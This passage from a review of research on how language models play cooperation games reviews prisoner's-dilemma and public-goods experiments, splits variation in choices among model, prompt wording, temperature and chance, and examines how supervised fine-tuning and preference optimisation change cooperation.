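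The paper reports a 33-fold decline in cooperation for OpenAI's models, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, the decline is about eightfold. Affonso also writes that upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would give someone a model that defects 33 times as often. This can't be right, because GPT-4o Mini already defected about half the time, so the defection rate could at most roughly double. The warning is still sound, since a company that relied on GPT-4o Mini's cooperation would get a very different negotiator after the upgrade.

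Affonso nevertheless calls the developer the main predictor of cooperation, ahead of model size and generation. The table cited as evidence gives each company's average and range, but doesn't compare the developer's effect with that of size or generation. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent among OpenAI's models and from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's, so knowing that a model comes from either company is little help in predicting how it will play.

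The models' written reasoning shows a similar pattern. Affonso measured whether each model's vocabulary was closer to that of its own company's models or to that of other companies' models, on a scale from −1 to 1. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48 and shared a recognisable style, with frequent references to fairness and mutual benefit. OpenAI's averaged −0.60, meaning that a typical OpenAI model wrote more like another company's models than like OpenAI's other models. Affonso suggests that constitutional AI may explain Anthropic's consistency but says the data aren't enough to establish the cause. The experiment compared finished models, so it can't separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining data or size.

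*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study by Payne and Alloui-Cros of King's College London and Oxford, provides another check. The researchers had small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete against classic strategies in seven tournaments, recording almost 32,000 model decisions. They varied the chance that a game would end after each round from 10 to 75 per cent, and in one tournament they kept adding a random player so that the competition could not stabilise.

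According to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*, Gemini's cooperation fell to 2.2 per cent when the chance of the game ending after each round was 75 per cent, while OpenAI's model kept cooperating almost every time. Gemini's response was better because, with the standard payoffs and a 25 per cent chance of another round, defecting against a grim-trigger player earns an average of about 5.3 points, while cooperating earns 4. Gemini also mentioned the short game in nearly all of its explanations.

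After cooperating with an opponent who defected, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 16 to 47 per cent for OpenAI's model and about 3 per cent for Gemini. But when Pal and colleagues put a later model, Claude Sonnet 4, in the same position, it never cooperated in 50 trials. Google's models have stayed unforgiving, but the ranking by overall cooperation has changed. OpenAI's model was more generous than Google's in the 2025 tournaments, whereas in Affonso's later experiment, GPT-5 Mini and Nano defected almost constantly and Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in most rounds.

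This instability is evidence against the idea that a company's models share a lasting character, but individual models could still have dispositions. Each new version comes from new training, so it can have a strong disposition that differs from its predecessor's.

### The same model under different instructions

For individual models, the more relevant evidence comes from testing the same model in several situations. Pal and colleagues did this by asking for a model's response to every possible result of the previous round, 50 times each, using settings that keep randomness low. This reveals how a model would answer a betrayal even if its partner never betrays it. These are the numbers of cooperative answers, out of 50, for four of the models:

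| Model | First round | After being exploited | After exploiting the other player | After both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

All four models always cooperated after mutual cooperation and differed only after a player had defected. GPT-4o never returned to cooperation after any defection, including its own. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only if the other player had just exploited it, a strategy called Forgiver. GPT-5 played much like Claude, except that after exploiting the other player it cooperated in only 27 of 50 trials.

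Claude Sonnet 4's strategy also stayed the same when the chance of the game ending after each round rose from 1 to 50 per cent, and across almost the whole range of payoffs the researchers tried. This is some of the best evidence for a disposition, though not necessarily a good one, since a sensible player would usually become less forgiving as the game became likely to end sooner. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did become less cooperative as the chance of the game ending increased.

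But adding one sentence to the prompt changed Claude's strategy. When told to maximise its own points, Claude Sonnet 4 almost always defected, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The original prompt already defined a player's final reward as its total points, so the new sentence added emphasis but hardly any information. Llama and GPT-5 still cooperated with cooperative partners. All five models almost always defected when told to exploit the other player as much as possible, and four of them always cooperated when told to be a saint.

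A supporter of the disposition view could reply that a disposition is what a model does by default. A generous employee who bargains hard when the boss demands it is still generous. This reply is reasonable for the instruction to exploit, but less so for the reminder about points, which did not change the players' goal.

Llama 3.3 70B behaved differently in two experiments even without an added instruction, which is a problem for the view. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, it cooperated in 99 of 100 trials after the other player had cooperated. In Affonso's, it cooperated only 14.3 per cent of the time when the other player had cooperated, and cooperated more often after a defection. Affonso pooled results from ten games, gave the model the whole history of play and let it reason in writing, while Pal and colleagues used one game, gave it only the last round and asked for a single letter.

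The option labels may also affect the models' choices. In Pal and colleagues' prompts, L always means cooperation and always comes first, so a model with a habit of choosing L would look cooperative, although that habit couldn't explain why most models chose R after being exploited. Affonso writes in the main text that the order of the options changed every round, but in an example in the supplement, the meaning of the letters changes too. If the program did this, a model could easily misread the record of earlier rounds, which might explain Llama's odd response to cooperation.

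Affonso planned to test cover stories, stated goals and personalities, but did not run these conditions at scale. The 25-model ranking therefore holds for only one style of prompt. It might differ under another, given how much layout changed GPT-5.2's play and how much one sentence changed Claude Sonnet 4's.

### How models respond to a similar partner

Some dispositions may have more to do with how a model reasons about other players than with how kind it is. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (August 2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar its partner was to it, as a score from 0 to 100 per cent, and ran ten trials for every score.

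In the one-shot test, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time when the prompt did not mention similarity. Yet in Affonso's repeated games, Gemini 3 Flash had cooperated in 57 per cent of its decisions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40 per cent. These two models apparently cooperate only when the other player can respond. It would be useful to run the same one-shot test on Claude Opus 4.6, because a model disposed to cooperate regardless of the consequences should cooperate there too.

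The similarity score then separated the models:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B went from always defecting at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent.
- GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 per cent, in 70 per cent of trials, and dropped back to zero at higher scores.
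- GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every score, with a slow rise in cooperation.

Players who all want as many points as possible could still differ like this. Suppose a score of $s$ means that the other player makes the same choice as you with probability $s$ and otherwise defects. With the standard payoffs, cooperating earns $3s$ on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when $s$ is above 1/3. Suppose instead that the other player makes the opposite choice to yours with probability $1-s$. Defecting then earns $s + 5(1-s)$ on average, and cooperating is better only when $s$ is above 5/7. If you treat the other player's choice as fixed, defecting is better at any score. Philosophers disagree about whether your own choice should count as evidence about the other player's.

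The models' written reasoning included all of these approaches. GPT-5.4 Mini tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, which explains why it defected even at 100 per cent. Self-interest was an important consideration for every model, and the total welfare of both players rarely came up. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify these explanations, and written reasoning may not reveal what produced a choice. Still, the pattern suggests that GPT-5.4 Mini was no more selfish than Gemini 3 Flash, but drew a different conclusion from the same score.

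In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a 2026 conference paper on seven frontier models, Za, Panos and Čuhel found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were likely to match their own as with a copy of themselves. The models seemed to respond to the expected match in behaviour rather than to the fact that the other player was a copy. Again, the size of the response differed substantially between models.

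These reactions are at least partly stable. In Kundu and colleagues' study, some models behaved consistently when the researchers changed the game, the payoffs or the description of similarity, but others cooperated much less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. None of the nine models belongs to the GPT-6 or Claude 5.5 generation. Reactions changed between earlier generations, so these newer models may not react in the same way.

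### Whether a disposition reaches beyond games

A disposition matters more if it also affects ordinary work. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open models from 12 families in six group games, then had teams of the same models write scientific reports. Ten copies of a model usually played together in two groups of five.

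The researchers measured how far each model was from the best outcome for the whole group, on a scale where 0 is that outcome and 1 is the selfish equilibrium. After they allowed for model size, mathematical ability and the game, only one of the 12 model families, Google's Gemma 4, clearly differed from the average. It was 0.14 closer to the best outcome. Mistral and GPT-OSS were an estimated 0.031 and 0.033 further away than average, but both differences could easily be zero. Each had only one model in the test, so a real difference would have been hard to detect. The game mattered far more than the family, with differences between games of up to half the scale.

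Kumar and colleagues also ran the games with a prompt written as prose, without the numbered rules. This changed the average result by only 0.007, which was not a credible effect. The result gives the disposition view only limited support, because it is an average over all the models. In the earlier notation, it measures $b_p$ and not $c_{m,p}$. Different models could have reacted in opposite ways that cancelled out, as partly happened when Han and colleagues multiplied the payoffs. Ruling this out would require reporting the effect for each model separately.

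For the scientific work, four teams of two or three copies of a model analysed a dataset in sequence and shared a budget. One team prepared the data, another built a predictive model, a third evaluated it, and the last wrote the report. GPT-5.4 Mini graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness on scales from 0 to 1. The researchers ran 17,388 of these projects and checked whether behaviour in the games predicted the grades, after allowing for model size and scores on standard tests of ability.

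The clearest predictor was a game in which two teams of five take units from a common pool of 200. Players lose a point for each unit they take. A team's output depends on the product of its members' withdrawals, so it falls to zero if any member takes nothing. But every unit taken also lowers both teams' output. Everyone gets 20 points if both teams produce enough, which requires at least six units each when all ten players take the same amount. Models that took more produced worse reports. An increase of one standard deviation in units taken was associated with a drop of 0.23 in completeness, 0.16 in quality and 0.02 in accuracy.

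This is probably better evidence about waste than about selfishness. Taking ten units uses more points than necessary and gains the player nothing. Taking two would be more selfish, since it saves the player points but may ruin the project for everyone. A model that uses resources carelessly in the game might well overspend a shared budget for the same reason.

The other games don't support a simple link between cooperation and good teamwork. In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so high effort is risky unless the others match it. Models that made more effort wrote reports that were slightly more accurate but less complete and of lower quality. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote reports that were of higher quality but less accurate and much less complete. In the two games about sharing a common resource, taking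 more predicted much higher quality in one and much lower quality in the other. Large opposite effects often appear when two measures are so similar that a statistical model can't separate their effects.

Kumar and colleagues describe the results as associations, not as proof that cooperative tendencies cause better work. The reported intervals are also probably much too narrow. The analysis has 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but each model has only one set of game scores, so there are only 41 independent cases for judging whether those scores matter. The analysis uses those 41 models to estimate coefficients for six game scores and five measures of ability, size and model type, and the paper's equation has no separate term for whatever else makes one model's reports better than another's.

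## How much of the variation each source explains

Randomness, wording and training can all affect how a model plays, and the three views differ mainly on how much each one matters. Researchers can compare these effects by splitting the total variance of the models' choices by source.

### Splitting the variance

Count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. If a model cooperates with probability $p$, the variance of its choice is $p(1-p)$. This is zero when the model always makes the same move and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when $p$ is one half. Now suppose an experimenter picks a wording $W$ at random and runs the model once. The law of total variance splits the variance of the result $Y$ in two:

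$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid W)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid W]\big)$$

The first term is the average variance among repeated runs of the same wording, which is due to chance. The second is the variance in cooperation rates across wordings.

Suppose the model cooperates with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 under three paraphrases. The average is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. Chance within a wording contributes (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09)/3, or 0.143. Differences between wordings contribute (0.16 + 0 + 0.16)/3, or 0.107. Wording therefore explains 43 per cent of the variance and chance 57 per cent, even though switching paraphrases can move the cooperation rate by 80 percentage points.

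Applying the same rule again adds a third layer, as *Brittlebench* (2026) does for test questions, rewordings and runs. For games, the extra layer is the model, so the total variance consists of the variance between the models' average cooperation rates, the variance between wordings for each model, and the variance between identical runs.

The variance between wordings can hide an interaction between model and wording. Suppose a second model cooperates with probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the same three paraphrases. Both models average 0.5, and so does each paraphrase across the two models. In this case, 43 per cent of the variance comes from how each model reacts to each paraphrase, even though the averages show no effect of either model or wording. An experiment can detect this only if it tests every model on every wording.

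### How temperature changes the split

When a model answers with a single token, its probability of cooperating depends on the margin $d$, the logit for cooperating minus the logit for defecting, and on the temperature $T$:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

In an earlier example, a business story moved the margin from +0.5 to −0.5. If a paraphrase did the same and the experimenter used both wordings equally often, these would be the results:

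| Temperature | Cooperation, original wording | Cooperation, paraphrase | Share of variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62% | 38% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 8% | 72% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The total variance is 0.25 in every row because the model cooperates half the time overall. Lowering the temperature only shifts variance from chance to wording, so removing the randomness makes the model look much more sensitive to wording.

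The opposite happens if the paraphrase doesn't change which move the model favours. If the margin falls from 1.5 to 0.5, cooperation drops from 82 to 62 per cent at temperature 1.0 but stays at 100 per cent at temperature zero. Temperature zero can therefore exaggerate sensitivity to wording or hide it completely.

The formula fits one-word answers. Written reasoning adds more chance, but a model's choices can still become more predictable if nearly all of its arguments lead to the same move. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, such as one third and two thirds. When the probabilities were unequal, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers, but in only 46 when it reasoned first. Following the stated probabilities would have produced about 666, so the model varied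 too much without reasoning and far too little with it.

### A military crisis simulation

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) made an early direct comparison of wording and chance. They asked four OpenAI models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to advise the American president during a fictional confrontation with China over Taiwan. The models answered in their own words, so the researchers could not count cooperative moves. They instead scored the inconsistency between pairs of answers using a measure based on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning.

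Answers start to differ in substance at a score of roughly 0.25. Two of Claude's answers with that score proposed the same three steps, with small differences in detail. GPT-4 gave two answers with a score of 0.73 between them. In one, it withdrew a damaged destroyer and held back further troops. In the other, it asked for a closed session of the UN Security Council, spent 200 million dollars on automated defences and let crews use non-lethal force.

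To measure the effect of chance, the researchers collected 20 responses to the same prompt at temperature 1.0, and repeated this with the OpenAI models at five other temperatures. To measure the effect of wording, they wrote two alternatives for every bullet point in the prompt and built 20 paraphrases by choosing among the versions at random. Each OpenAI model answered each paraphrase once at temperature zero. The researchers excluded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from this test because its provider did not guarantee identical answers at temperature zero.

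The strict paraphrases produced much less inconsistency than sampling at temperature 1.0. For three of the four OpenAI models, they produced about as much as temperature 0.2, and for GPT-4 they produced less. The researchers also tried larger changes, such as a different crisis, a different role for the model or a different country to advise. For most of the models, these produced about as much inconsistency as temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8. But an adviser may have good reasons to treat a dispute between Greece and Turkey differently from one over Taiwan, so this result doesn't measure sensitivity to wording alone.

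According to one version of the study's abstract, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can cause more inconsistency than temperature sampling in most of the models. For strict paraphrases, the results support this only at temperatures below 0.2. The claim does not appear in the abstract of the version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of chance somewhat relative to wording, because the score measures differences between texts. Two answers that recommend the same action in different words still score higher than two identical answers, and sampling at temperature 1.0 produces a lot of this variation. The study also measured the effects of wording and chance at different temperatures, so the two figures can't be added as parts of one total. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) builds on this work with repeated runs,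 shuffled answer options and extra framing sentences, but its summary of the earlier study reports both effects without ranking them.

### A split from a real game

Foster's main experiment gives enough detail to calculate how much of the variation each source explains in one game. The game is a version of matching pennies in which one player, Row, wins more by matching the other player's choice. If Row chooses Top and the other player chooses Left, Row gets a base prize times a multiplier. All the other prizes are one or two times the base prize. In equilibrium, Row chooses Top half the time whatever the multiplier, because Row's mix only has to keep the other player from gaining by favoring one option.

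Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt, which differed only in the letters and order of the options. The open models answered each version 40 times at temperature 1.0. The table covers two of these models playing as Row with a base prize of 100 dollars and replying immediately with a letter. The last two columns are calculated from Foster's results for each version.

| Model | Multiplier | Chose Top | Variance from chance | Variance between versions |
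|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 92.3% | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 2 | 48.8% | 44% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4 | 67.3% | 90% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8 | 67.3% | 87% | 13% |

At the two lower multipliers, Gemma 4 chose Top every time when Top came first in the prompt and never when it came second. Its overall rate was therefore exactly half, which looks like perfect equilibrium play even though the order of the options determined every choice. For Qwen3.8, most of the variance at the higher multipliers was chance. Differences between prompt versions accounted for 10 per cent, but with 40 runs per version, chance alone would produce about 2 points of that. The larger source of variation therefore differed between the two models, although they played the same game with the same prompts.

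Changing a single prize also changed the share within one model. With a multiplier of 2, the game is symmetrical and the payoffs give Row no reason to prefer either option, so the margin is close to zero and a small effect from the order or the letters can decide the choice. A larger prize for Top moves the margin away from zero, which makes the same effect less likely to change the choice.

Reasoning sharpened this contrast. When the multiplier was 8, all six models in the experiment, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, chose Top in at least 95 per cent of their replies as Row when they reasoned, so there was very little variance to explain. When the multiplier was 2, they chose whichever option came first in at least 96 per cent of replies, so the order accounted for at least 87 per cent of the variance.

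A full paraphrase is a bigger change than changing letters and order, so paraphrases might well explain more of the variation. But players in matching pennies should be nearly indifferent between their options, and sensitivity to presentation may be lower in a prisoner's dilemma where a model has a clear preference.

### Estimates from other games

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested a wider range of games and more elaborate changes of wording. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, Gemma 3 12B and two Llama 3.1 models seven one-shot games, each with 40 cover stories that kept the rules and payoffs the same. The models answered repeatedly at temperature 1.0. The researchers predicted each model's choices from the payoffs alone, then from the payoffs and the story it had read. On average, the story explained an extra 7.6 per cent of the variance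 when models answered directly and 3.4 per cent when they reasoned first.

These figures seem small beside the reversals that Ye and colleagues found, partly because they are averages over models and games. Another reason is that a simple indicator for each story measures whether the story raises or lowers choices in general, but would miss a change in how a model responds to the payoffs.

The effect looks larger on the study's main measure. Dong and colleagues learned a rule connecting payoffs to choices from some of the stories, then compared it with a rule learned from a new story. The difference between the two rules, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.349. This is a worst case over all possible ways of scoring the predictions, so it does not mean that 35 per cent of choices changed, but it is still useful for comparing games. The average was 0.052 for choices between lotteries, 0.464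 for public goods games and 0.525 for trust games. Wording therefore seems to matter most in the kinds of games researchers use to measure cooperation.

Reasoning cut the difference by 80 per cent in games with explicit payoff tables but raised it by 21 per cent in the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. The researchers suggest that reasoning can bring in different ideas about fairness depending on the story.

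For the prisoner's dilemma, the closest thing to a full split comes from the payoff-scaling experiment by Han and colleagues. In an analysis that added a sixth model, they calculated a cooperation rate for each of 300 combinations of model, multiplier and language, then split the variance of those rates:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 44.8% |
| Model's own reaction to the multiplier | 19.1% |
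| Model's own reaction to the language | 18.0% |
| Unexplained | 9.5% |

The remaining 8.6 per cent comes from other terms, such as effects of the multiplier or language that all the models share. The largest share of the variation comes from each model's general leaning, which supports the disposition view. But differences in how the models react to the multiplier and language account for nearly as much, 37.1 per cent. Some of the language share may come from contradictory instructions in two of the translations.

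Each of these rates is an average over 40 games, which removes most of the random variation. The published sums of squares imply that the variance of the 300 rates is about 0.036. If roughly half of all moves were cooperative, the variance of a single move was about 0.25. Differences between the combinations would then explain only about 14 per cent of the variance in single moves, including about 6 per cent from the models' general leanings. Some of the other 86 per cent comes from differences in persona and history of play within each combination rather than from randomness. Still, knowing which model is playing helps very little in predicting its next move, although it helps a lot in predicting its average over hundreds of moves.

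The size of the rewording matters too. Kumar and colleagues found that changing the prompt in their group games had almost no average effect, but according to their appendix, the only difference was "Now make your decision" versus "Please make your decision now". Their result is therefore weak evidence about how models would react to a different layout or a full paraphrase.

### Estimates from outside games

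Each source's share of the variation can depend on what researchers measure, even in the same set of answers. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explain 36 per cent of the variance in the originality of models' ideas, the choice of model 41 per cent, and differences between repeated answers 11 per cent. For the quantity of output, the corresponding shares are 4, 51 and 34 per cent. In strategic games, the shares might likewise differ between a cooperation rate and a measure of how a player responds to betrayal.

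Changing the whole method of questioning has much larger effects. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) used five methods to ask eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory. The main analysis excluded three models that gave too many unusable answers. Among the other five, 87.6 per cent of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's was specific to the combination of model, method and outcome. Only 12.4 per cent would carry over to a new method. But the methods included forced choices and requests for an exchange rate between outcomes, which differ far more than paraphrases do. The study also has only one author and came from a short research sprint.

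*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three prompting strategies and concluded, by contrast, that the prompt, including its interactions with the model, explained only a small share of the variance compared with other sources.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies divides the variance in a prisoner's dilemma among the model, strict paraphrasing and chance. Foster covers a different game and varies only labels and order, while Dong and colleagues vary whole stories. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, lists multiple wordings and independent repeated runs as future work.

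*Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) comes close to separating the effects of wording and randomness in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money. It tested each model ten times on each of ten neutral versions of the instructions, which is enough to calculate how much of the variation comes from each source. However, each model converted its own open-ended answers into amounts, so mistakes in that step could look like changes in its decisions.

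*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the effects of randomness, wording and training on answers to questions about cultural values. It estimates the effect of randomness from ten runs of one wording with different random seeds, and the effect of wording from 30 wordings at temperature zero. Because temperature changes how the variance divides between these two sources, a study that separates them should measure both at the same temperature.

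The experiment for games would give every model every paraphrase, with several runs of each at the same temperature. It should use many paraphrases rather than many runs of one. If $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between wordings and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance from chance, the standard error of a model's average over $n_w$ wordings with $n_r$ runs each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_w n_r}}$$

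In the three-paraphrase example, the variance is 0.107 between wordings and 0.143 between runs of the same wording. With these variances, running one wording 400 times estimates the model's average across wordings with a standard error of 33 percentage points. Running 40 wordings ten times each reduces the standard error to 5.5 points. Four hundred runs of one wording are therefore a poor guide to how a model plays under other wordings.

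Averaging over wordings and runs works because each is a sample from a larger set of similar ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging does not work in the same way for temperature or choice of model, so researchers should report how results change with each. For games, this means repeating the whole experiment at two or more temperatures, including the one people normally use.

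A repeated game would make the sources of variation harder to separate, because players react to each other and can turn a small effect of wording into a large one. Showing each model a fixed record of earlier rounds and asking for one move would be simpler. Running 40 paraphrases ten times at each of two temperatures takes 800 answers per model for each record. Comparing records with and without a betrayal would also show whether a paraphrase changes a model's general willingness to cooperate or only its response to being exploited.

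## Which stage of training produces cooperation or defection

In the payoff-scaling experiment by Han and colleagues, each model's general leaning explained more of the variation in cooperation rates than any other source. Those leanings must come from training, but it isn't obvious which stage produces them. A model could pick up cooperation in pretraining, from text in which people mostly try to get along, or in post-training, when its developer rewards helpful and considerate answers.

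### The case for preference training

The common view is that cooperation comes from post-training. People who rate answers tend to prefer agreeable ones, so preference optimisation should produce an agreeable model, which should then cooperate in games. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) cites earlier work that attributed GPT-4's human-like cooperation to RLHF.

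Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, found early support for this view. They described games as short stories, such as one about two smartphone companies deciding whether to share patents, and asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models to choose between the options. Among the models trained to follow instructions, larger ones cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma and favoured equal splits more in the dictator game. The larger models also preferred punishments proportionate to the harm and rejected stingy offers more often. The choices of untuned GPT-3 models hardly changed with size, so Chan and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning plays a crucial role.

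However, the untuned models could have cooperated at any steady rate, high or low, and still shown a flat trend. They may also have been poor at answering multiple-choice questions, in which case the flat trend would reflect that weakness. The prisoner's dilemma stories were often faulty too. One of the tuned models wrote 400 of them and paid raters accepted 136, but when the researchers checked a sample, they found errors in the raters' answers for 85 per cent of the stories in it.

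The models also gave much the same answers whether a story described a single meeting or an endlessly repeated one. They probably weren't calculating whether cooperation would benefit the player, and may have chosen the answer that sounds fair. The largest tuned model cooperated much less when told to act as a game theorist, so it was evidently capable of defecting.

### Seven model families before and after post-training

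A more direct test is to compare the same model before and after each stage of training. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) does this for seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It tests three checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) from each family: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after preference or reward optimisation. In the last stage, four families used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the weights using pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring model. The other three used reinforcement learning. One of the seven families starts from Mistral 7B, which the company Hugging Face tuned to produce Zephyr.

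The experiment used the public goods game, a trust game with one investor and two trustees, and five other games:

- In the common-pool game, three players choose low or high extraction from a shared resource. High extraction earns a player more but lowers everyone's return.
- In the donation game, a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can pay a cost to give a benefit to each of the others.
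- In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player pays, so each player hopes that someone else will.
- In the assurance game, a project pays off only if enough players join, while staying out earns a safe 3 points.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount. Both receive roughly the lower claim, but the lower claimant gets a bonus and the higher one a penalty, so each has a reason to undercut the other slightly.

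Copies of one checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds, with five runs for each of 84 payoff settings. The players saw either the last two rounds or the last forty. The prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round and asked for long-run points, and the models wrote a short rationale before each choice. These are the average cooperation rates with forty rounds visible, calculated from the paper's figures for four payoff levels in each game:

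| Game | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common pool | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | 87% | 76% | 78% |

The trust game had the same pattern, with the base models cooperating most. Contrary to the common view, post-training lowered cooperation on average. Most of the fall happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference optimisation.

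The traveller's dilemma is an exception. On a scale from 0 (the lowest claim) to 100 (the highest), the average claim rose from about 40 in the base models to 67 after fine-tuning and 62 after optimisation. Liu and colleagues report claims separately from cooperation rates, but two players who claim high amounts both do well, and *The Memory Curse* counts the highest claim as cooperation. By that standard, post-training made the models more cooperative in this game.

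Post-trained models also responded more to the payoffs than base models did. In the public goods game, the researchers raised the net cost of contributing one unit from 0.2 to 0.6. A straight-line fit to the contribution rates showed a fall of about 3 percentage points in the base models, 10 after fine-tuning and 11 after optimisation. In the assurance game, making success less rewarding had no overall effect on base models but lowered participation by 8 points after fine-tuning and 12 after optimisation.

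### Whether the base models were cooperating

The average cooperation rates describe few of the individual models. These are the rates for each family in two of the games, again with forty rounds visible and averaged over the payoff levels. The three figures in each cell are for the base model, the fine-tuned model and the optimised model:

| Family | Public goods | Donation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 10%, 7%, 13% | 2%, 0%, 1% |
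| SmolLM2 | 100%, 38%, 36% | 100%, 10%, 5% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned into Zephyr | 48%, 54%, 89% | 48%, 27%, 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned into Tülu 3 | 98%, 38%, 30% | 89%, 14%, 6% |
| InternLM2 | 37%, 39%, 46% | 42%, 31%, 35% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99%, 36%, 4% | 96%, 9%, 4% |
| Qwen3 8B, tuned into Nemotron-Cascade | 16%, 53%, 41% | 1%, 4%, 3% |

The average fall in the public goods game comes entirely from SmolLM2, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeekMath, whose base models contributed almost every time. In the other four families, the optimised model contributed more than the base model. The donation game results fit the paper's conclusion better, but the largest falls there come from the same three families.

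Those three base models probably were not being generous. SmolLM2 contributed practically 100 per cent of the time however much contributing cost. But in the traveller's dilemma, where cooperating means making a high claim, its average claim was only 4 out of 100. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeekMath claimed about 27 and 32.

One possible explanation is a bias towards certain labels, like the one Sobotka and colleagues found. In *The Memory Curse*, the label A0 stood for contributing in the public goods game, while A3 stood for the highest claim in the traveller's dilemma. Liu and colleagues built on part of that set-up. If they kept a similar order, a model that always picked the first label would contribute every time in the public goods game and claim the minimum in the traveller's dilemma, which is nearly what SmolLM2 did. In that case, post-training might have removed a label bias rather than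 a tendency to cooperate.

The base version of Mistral 7B has a different problem, in that changing the payoffs within a game hardly affected its choices. It contributed between 47.9 and 48.8 per cent of the time at every cost in the public goods game, and it stayed within a few percentage points of half in the donation game and the volunteer's dilemma, much as random choice would. Its choices weren't entirely random, because its rate was about 63 per cent in the common-pool game and 73 per cent in the assurance game, so something in those prompts did affect them.

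Liu and colleagues answer part of this concern by pointing out that base models wrote a rationale before choosing, as the later checkpoints did, and that some of them responded to the record of play. OLMo 3's base model also clearly responded to payoffs. It volunteered 83 per cent of the time when volunteering meant giving up a little of its payoff and 30 per cent when it meant giving up a lot, a larger change than at either later stage. These results show that some base models used the information in the prompt, but they don't show that Mistral 7B did.

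Among the base models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 behaved most like real players. They almost never donated, which is the best choice within a single round, and they almost always joined the assurance project, where cooperating is best if the others join too. They also volunteered less as the cost rose. Because both donated so rarely, post-training could hardly make them donate less.

### The memory curse

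The main claim in *COOPSHIFT* is about how models respond to a longer record of past rounds. It builds on *The Memory Curse*, in which seven models played four games for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the prompt included more of the past, a pattern the researchers called the memory curse. In the public goods game, for example, GPT-OSS-120B contributed 75 per cent of the time with two past rounds in the prompt and 4 per cent with eighty. Some of the 18 declines were much smaller, such as Mistral 7B's fall from 38 to 35 per cent in the trust game.

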